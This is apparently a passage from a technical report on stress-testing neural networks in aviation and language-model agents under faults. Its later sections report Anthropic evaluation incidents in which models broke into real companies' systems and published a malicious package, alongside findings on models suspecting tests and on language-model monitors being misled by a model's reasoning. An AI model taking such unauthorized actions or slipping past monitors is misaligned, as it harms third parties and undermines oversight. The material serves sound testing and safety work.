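Verifying the whole aircraft is harder still, because each output changes the next image. NASA (2024) reports progress by replacing the learned component with a simpler abstraction, and taxiway centreline tracking is one case study. An analyst could, for example, replace the network with its measured error rates in each condition and calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The calculation would depend on the stress test that supplied those rates. Daw and Holloway summarise another case study, which combines formal verification of a collision-avoidance network with an in-flight safety net so that the argument does not depend on the proof alone.

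### Rules and standards in preparation

No finished European rule or joint industry standard yet specifies how much robustness evidence an aviation applicant needs for a neural network. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies as of 10 September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

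The first proposal covers systems that assist or work with people. The GE runway system would qualify if a pilot could override it, but the version with no human would not. EASA's concept paper, *Proposed Issue 03*, extends the agency's technical guidance to such advanced automation, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA published the paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It is guidance for later rulemaking, not a regulation.

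In a September summary of the framework behind both documents, EASA (2026) includes robustness testing in the evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant has verified the model's robustness. It also expects a clear link to the safety assessment. Adverse stress testing fits these requests well, but the summary gives no severity levels, error limits or numbers of tests, so an applicant would have to justify its own.

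The most detailed guidance may come from a joint standard that SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its June 2026 annual report, and neither organization appears to have announced its publication by early December. EUROCAE plans to release supporting information in mid-2027.

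The draft's title describes it as a process standard for development and certification approval. Such standards usually specify activities and records, so the final text may require robustness verification without setting an acceptable error in fog or darkness. Until the final text is published, a team can agree with the authority on the conditions, limits and evidence before testing starts, and keep a record of the failed versions and their results as well as the version that passed.

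## Testing language models and agents under foreseeable conditions

Stress testing a language model follows the same sequence of steps as stress testing the runway network, but most of the steps are harder. Agents are the hardest case. An agent is a program that lets a language model act by using tools, such as a search engine or a booking database. The model writes a request to a tool, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. An airline that used an agent to change customers' bookings would have to test the model, the tools and the program that connects them.

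### What changes

The runway network takes in 128 pixels and returns two numbers, but nobody can write down the range of inputs for a booking agent, which takes in whatever customers type and whatever its tools return. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), classical reliability engineering assumes a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions, and agents currently lack all three. The company that trains the model cannot supply them, because its customers choose the uses after release. But the airline knows which tools its agent has, what passengers usually ask for and which mistakes cost money, so it can write something close to an operational design domain (ODD).

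Outputs also vary between runs. Even when Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word selection where they could, agents often solved a task in one run and failed it in the next. Suppose one agent succeeds at every task 90% of the time, while another always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. Both score 90%, but they differ on a measure called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed. With five runs, it is $0.9^5$, or 59%, for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second agent is easier to use safely because an operator can identify the tasks that fail and exclude them.

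Correct answers are harder to define for agents because an agent can reach the same goal by many routes. It is usually most reliable to check the final state of the system the agent works on. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database after each run with the correct one. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines this check with metamorphic testing, in which a reworded request must lead to an equivalent final state.

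When there is no database to check, testers often have another language model grade the result, but its grades can be unreliable. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did a series of unit conversions from memory instead of using its tools. The grading model gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its choice of tools.

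### Foreseeable conditions for a booking agent

The sources of conditions described earlier still apply, with server logs and support tickets in place of weather records. The airline's list might begin like this.

| Condition | Example | What sets the severity |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded or misspelt request | "pls chnage my flt to fri" | Share of words altered |
| Another language | The same request in Portuguese, or half in English | The languages that passengers use |
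| Long context | The passenger gave the booking number 200 messages ago | Amount of text between a fact and its use |
| Failed or slow tool | The flight search returns an error, or takes 40 seconds | Share of calls affected, length of the delay, whether a retry works |
| Stale data | The search returns last week's fares | Age of the data, whether the date is visible |
| Conflicting instructions | The airline's rules forbid a refund that its website promises | Number of conflicts, whether one source clearly has priority |
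| Wrong permissions | The agent cannot open the booking, or can open everyone's | Which records and actions are wrongly closed or open |

Instructions that an attacker hides in a web page are adversarial inputs and need separate tests.

Iannillo and colleagues used public fault reports to decide which tool faults to test. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and results. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and had a language model classify the failures. Of the failures they could use, 71% were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results with no error message, and 10% were delays or missing responses. In 91% of cases, the fault lasted until somebody repaired it.

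These percentages describe what people report, which differs from what happens most often, because few people write a bug report about a search that failed once and worked a second later. An airline with server logs should therefore use them to estimate how often faults occur, and use public reports mainly to find kinds of fault that the logs do not yet contain.

### A fault-injection test

In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. For the booking agent, the test could go as follows.

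1. **Baseline.** The team prepares 100 booking tasks with known correct final states and runs them on a copy of the database with no faults. It then repeats them with the fault-injecting program in place but inactive, to check that the program itself does not affect the results.
2. **One fault type at a time.** The injector sits between the agent and its tools and changes a chosen response, for instance by replacing a search result with a timeout. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record all the tool responses in a clean run and replay them with exactly one changed, so that the first difference between the runs is easier to attribute to the fault.
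3. **Repeated runs.** The team runs each task five times for every fault. Five runs of one task are not five independent tests, for the same reason that frames of one video are not. If the team compares two agents, both should face the same schedule of faults, as in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026).
4. **Three scores.** The team records separately whether the agent completed the task, whether it stopped safely and reported the problem, and whether it took a harmful action.

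Severity needs care, especially in the third step. If each call has a 20% chance of failing, a task with two calls has a 36% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten calls has an 89% chance. Long tasks may then look fragile only because they involve more faults.

The next table uses invented results to show why the three scores have to stay separate. The remaining runs failed without doing harm.

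| Fault | Completed | Stopped safely | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 2% | 1% |
| Search fails once | 92% | 4% | 1% |
| Booking tool fails throughout | 0% | 95% | 2% |
| Booking succeeds, but the confirmation is lost | 72% | 6% | 20% |
| Search returns old fares | 60% | 5% | 32% |

Task completion is lowest when the booking tool fails throughout, because nobody could complete a booking without it. In that case, the agent almost always does the right thing and stops. The last two rows are much more worrying, because passengers end up with two tickets or the wrong price.

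Testers should measure harm in the affected system, since an agent's own report may be wrong. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent program with ten kinds of fault, including crashes and lost responses, and kept a separate record at the target system of every action that took effect. Simpler versions of the program carried out the action more than once in 117 of 200 cases involving a crash or a repeated request. The version with all the safeguards never did. When Xu turned off the step that checks the target system after a crash, the program still never repeated an action, but in all 100 relevant cases it could no longer determine whether the action had happened.

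Xu replayed prerecorded model outputs, so these differences come entirely from the software around the model. Engineers can write exact requirements for much of that software, such as "a repeated request shall not create a second booking", and test them conventionally. This is usually better than relying on the model to check.

### What recent studies found

Published results on agents' tolerance of faults differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from the faults that the researchers chose.

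Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, calculations and reading files. They ran each task five times, wrote five rewordings of it with typing errors and abbreviations, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of an injected fault. Most models did almost as well with the faults as without them. Rewording reduced performance more, although generally less in the newest models.

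The result for tool faults is weaker than it looks. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the experiment ran that way, the share of calls in which the agent saw a fault was only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

or about 2%. A task with ten calls would have a 19% chance of containing a visible fault, compared with the 89% that the nominal rate suggests.

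By contrast, Iannillo and colleagues injected mostly permanent faults, in the proportions they had found in public reports. They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, three agent programs, three random seeds and three conditions (no injector, an inactive injector and an active one), for a total of 1,350 runs. With active faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 420 of the 450 runs with the active injector finished without crashing or timing out, so a team that monitored only crashes would have missed most of the damage.

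The larger gpt-oss model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but two models from one family are too few to support a general conclusion about size. When a tool is permanently broken, some tasks become impossible and even a perfect agent would lose points, so the fall in score combines these unavoidable losses with the agent's own mistakes. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that the injector triggered were temporary, so the study measures almost nothing about recovery from brief faults, the main kind that Rabanser and colleagues simulated.

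Mazumder and Lia separate obvious faults from silent ones. They gave five agents 120 scenarios with one fault each. Their pass criteria give an agent credit for admitting that it could not get an answer. The table leaves out the 40 scenarios that involve attacks or planted falsehoods.

| Agent | Tool errors (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39 | 29 |
| Gemini, both set-ups | 40 | 19 |
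| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 |
| Llama | 26 | 13 |

The tool errors are timeouts, error messages, refused permissions and renamed data fields. The bad data are stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results, which arrive without warning. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Adding an automatic retry raised Llama's result for timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but none of the tested remedies helped much with stale data. Each fault type has only ten scenarios, so small differences between agents mean little, but the gap between the two columns is too large and consistent to be chance.

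*AgentNoiseBench*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2's success rate on a newer version of τ-bench fell from 81% to 72% when requests were unclear or contradictory, and to 61% when tools returned faulty results. But the researchers tuned the program that wrote the disturbances to reduce another model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The disturbances are therefore partly adversarial, and the results probably overstate the effect of ordinary faults.

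Gupta is one of the few to combine conditions, testing reworded requests with and without tool faults. Averaged over both settings, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording tested. The experiment used only 20 tasks, so a different selection could change these figures considerably.

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested in these studies, so the methods will remain useful for longer than the scores. None of the results above covers other languages or very long contexts separately, so an airline whose passengers write in Portuguese, for example, would have to run its own tests in Portuguese.

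### Models connected to the internet by mistake

In 2026, an unplanned fault gave agents more access than their testers intended. Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on a simulated company's machines. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises.

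Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a set of runs that this review had missed, and they revealed a fourth incident, which it disclosed in September. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found no others as serious. The four incidents involved different models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to get the flag from its target, found a real company with almost the same name and broke into its systems. This happened in four separate runs.
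- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** made its own target unreachable by accident and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so did not work, and the model later broke into a third party's machine.

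In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When Mythos 5 judged each tool result without the rest of the run, it classified 79% of them as probably coming from real systems, but its reasoning during the run had clearly classified about 1% that way.

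### Whether the condition was foreseeable

The open connection was a clearly foreseeable part of the condition, because leaving a connection open on a machine that should be isolated is an ordinary configuration error. Any list of conditions for testing an agent should include wrong permissions. The July report says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

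The full combination of conditions was harder to predict. The instructions were false, the surroundings looked partly simulated and partly real, and the models could not get the flag by the intended route. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested models in a cybersecurity exercise with such mixed signals and no permitted solution. Testers could still have listed each condition separately, and a plan to test conditions in pairs would have included an open connection with an impossible task.

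Incident records help a team foresee the next failure only if someone reads them. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, at least two months before any of the others, but nobody noticed it until August.

### What a stress test would have measured

A stress test could have recreated the situation on a simulated internet, where the model could do no harm. Testers would vary whether the flag was reachable, how strongly the evidence suggested a real target, and how clearly the instructions limited the search. They would count how often the model stayed within the exercise, stopped and reported the problem, or attacked an outside system.

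Anthropic later built such a test. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not failure rates in use. In the earlier formula $P = u \times c \times f$, the test gives a rough and probably high estimate of $f$, the chance of failure once the condition is present. Anthropic does not know $c$, how often the condition arises in use.

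The original full runs took between about 10 and 34 hours each, so the 2,995 runs needed earlier to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take at least about 30,000 hours. Anthropic therefore also restarted the recorded runs from critical points, changed one piece of evidence and let the model continue. This table shows how often Opus 4.7 went on to access the real company's systems.

| Change to the recorded run | Accessed the real systems |
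|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company is an established business | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

By varying one factor at a time, the team learned which kind of warning works for this model. Evidence that access was forbidden changed the model's behavior substantially, but evidence that the company was real had no effect.

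The team measured how quickly a warning to Mythos 5 loses its effect. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model in 90% of restarts when it was the last thing the model had read. The figure fell to 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. This is a severity curve like the ones for fog, with turns in place of metres. An instruction that appears only at the start of a 34-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end. However, all these restarts come from a few recordings, so the results are more reliable for those situations than for new ones.

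The incidents also show a danger in using language models to score harm. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, itself based on a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### When the model suspects a test

A stress test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. An image network should process a test image the same way as an equally foggy image in service. A language model, however, may detect signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a customer whose messages read like a machine's, and act differently. The measured rate of harmful actions could then be too low if the model is more careful because it infers that someone is checking, or too high if it is less careful because it infers that nobody can get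 hurt.

The second effect may have distorted Anthropic's simulated exercise. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model treated some part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. It was correct, and the test cannot show what it would have done in a real system.

In at least one recent model, such suspicion is very common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, but such a high rate leaves very few runs without suspicion for comparison. If a team ran 1,000 tests and the model raised no suspicion in 40 of them, finding no harmful actions in those 40 would show only that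 the rate of harmful actions without suspicion is below about 7%. Some of the 40 may also be no different from the rest, because models do not always write down everything that affects their behaviour.

The most obvious response is to make tests more realistic, for example by using real customer requests, copies of working systems and recorded tool responses. Restarting a recorded run also helps because its first part is genuine. But Anthropic finds it difficult to build an environment that a well-behaved model would believe is real, and giving a model more realistic access during a test can lead to more real damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

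A team can also vary how strongly a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic did this by restarting a run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of restarts, much the same as without the signs. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have accompanied its harmful actions without causing them. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. If a model acts the same way across such variations, a team has better reason to apply the test results to real use.

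A model's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters less for ordinary faults. The model has little reason to handle a timeout or an outdated fare differently because of it, and a hidden weakness in reading dates will appear either way. Suspicion matters most for harmful actions and safe stopping, where the model's view of the consequences can change what it does. For those, a team should compare test results with logs from actual use to check whether the agent stops as often after real tool failures as after injected ones.
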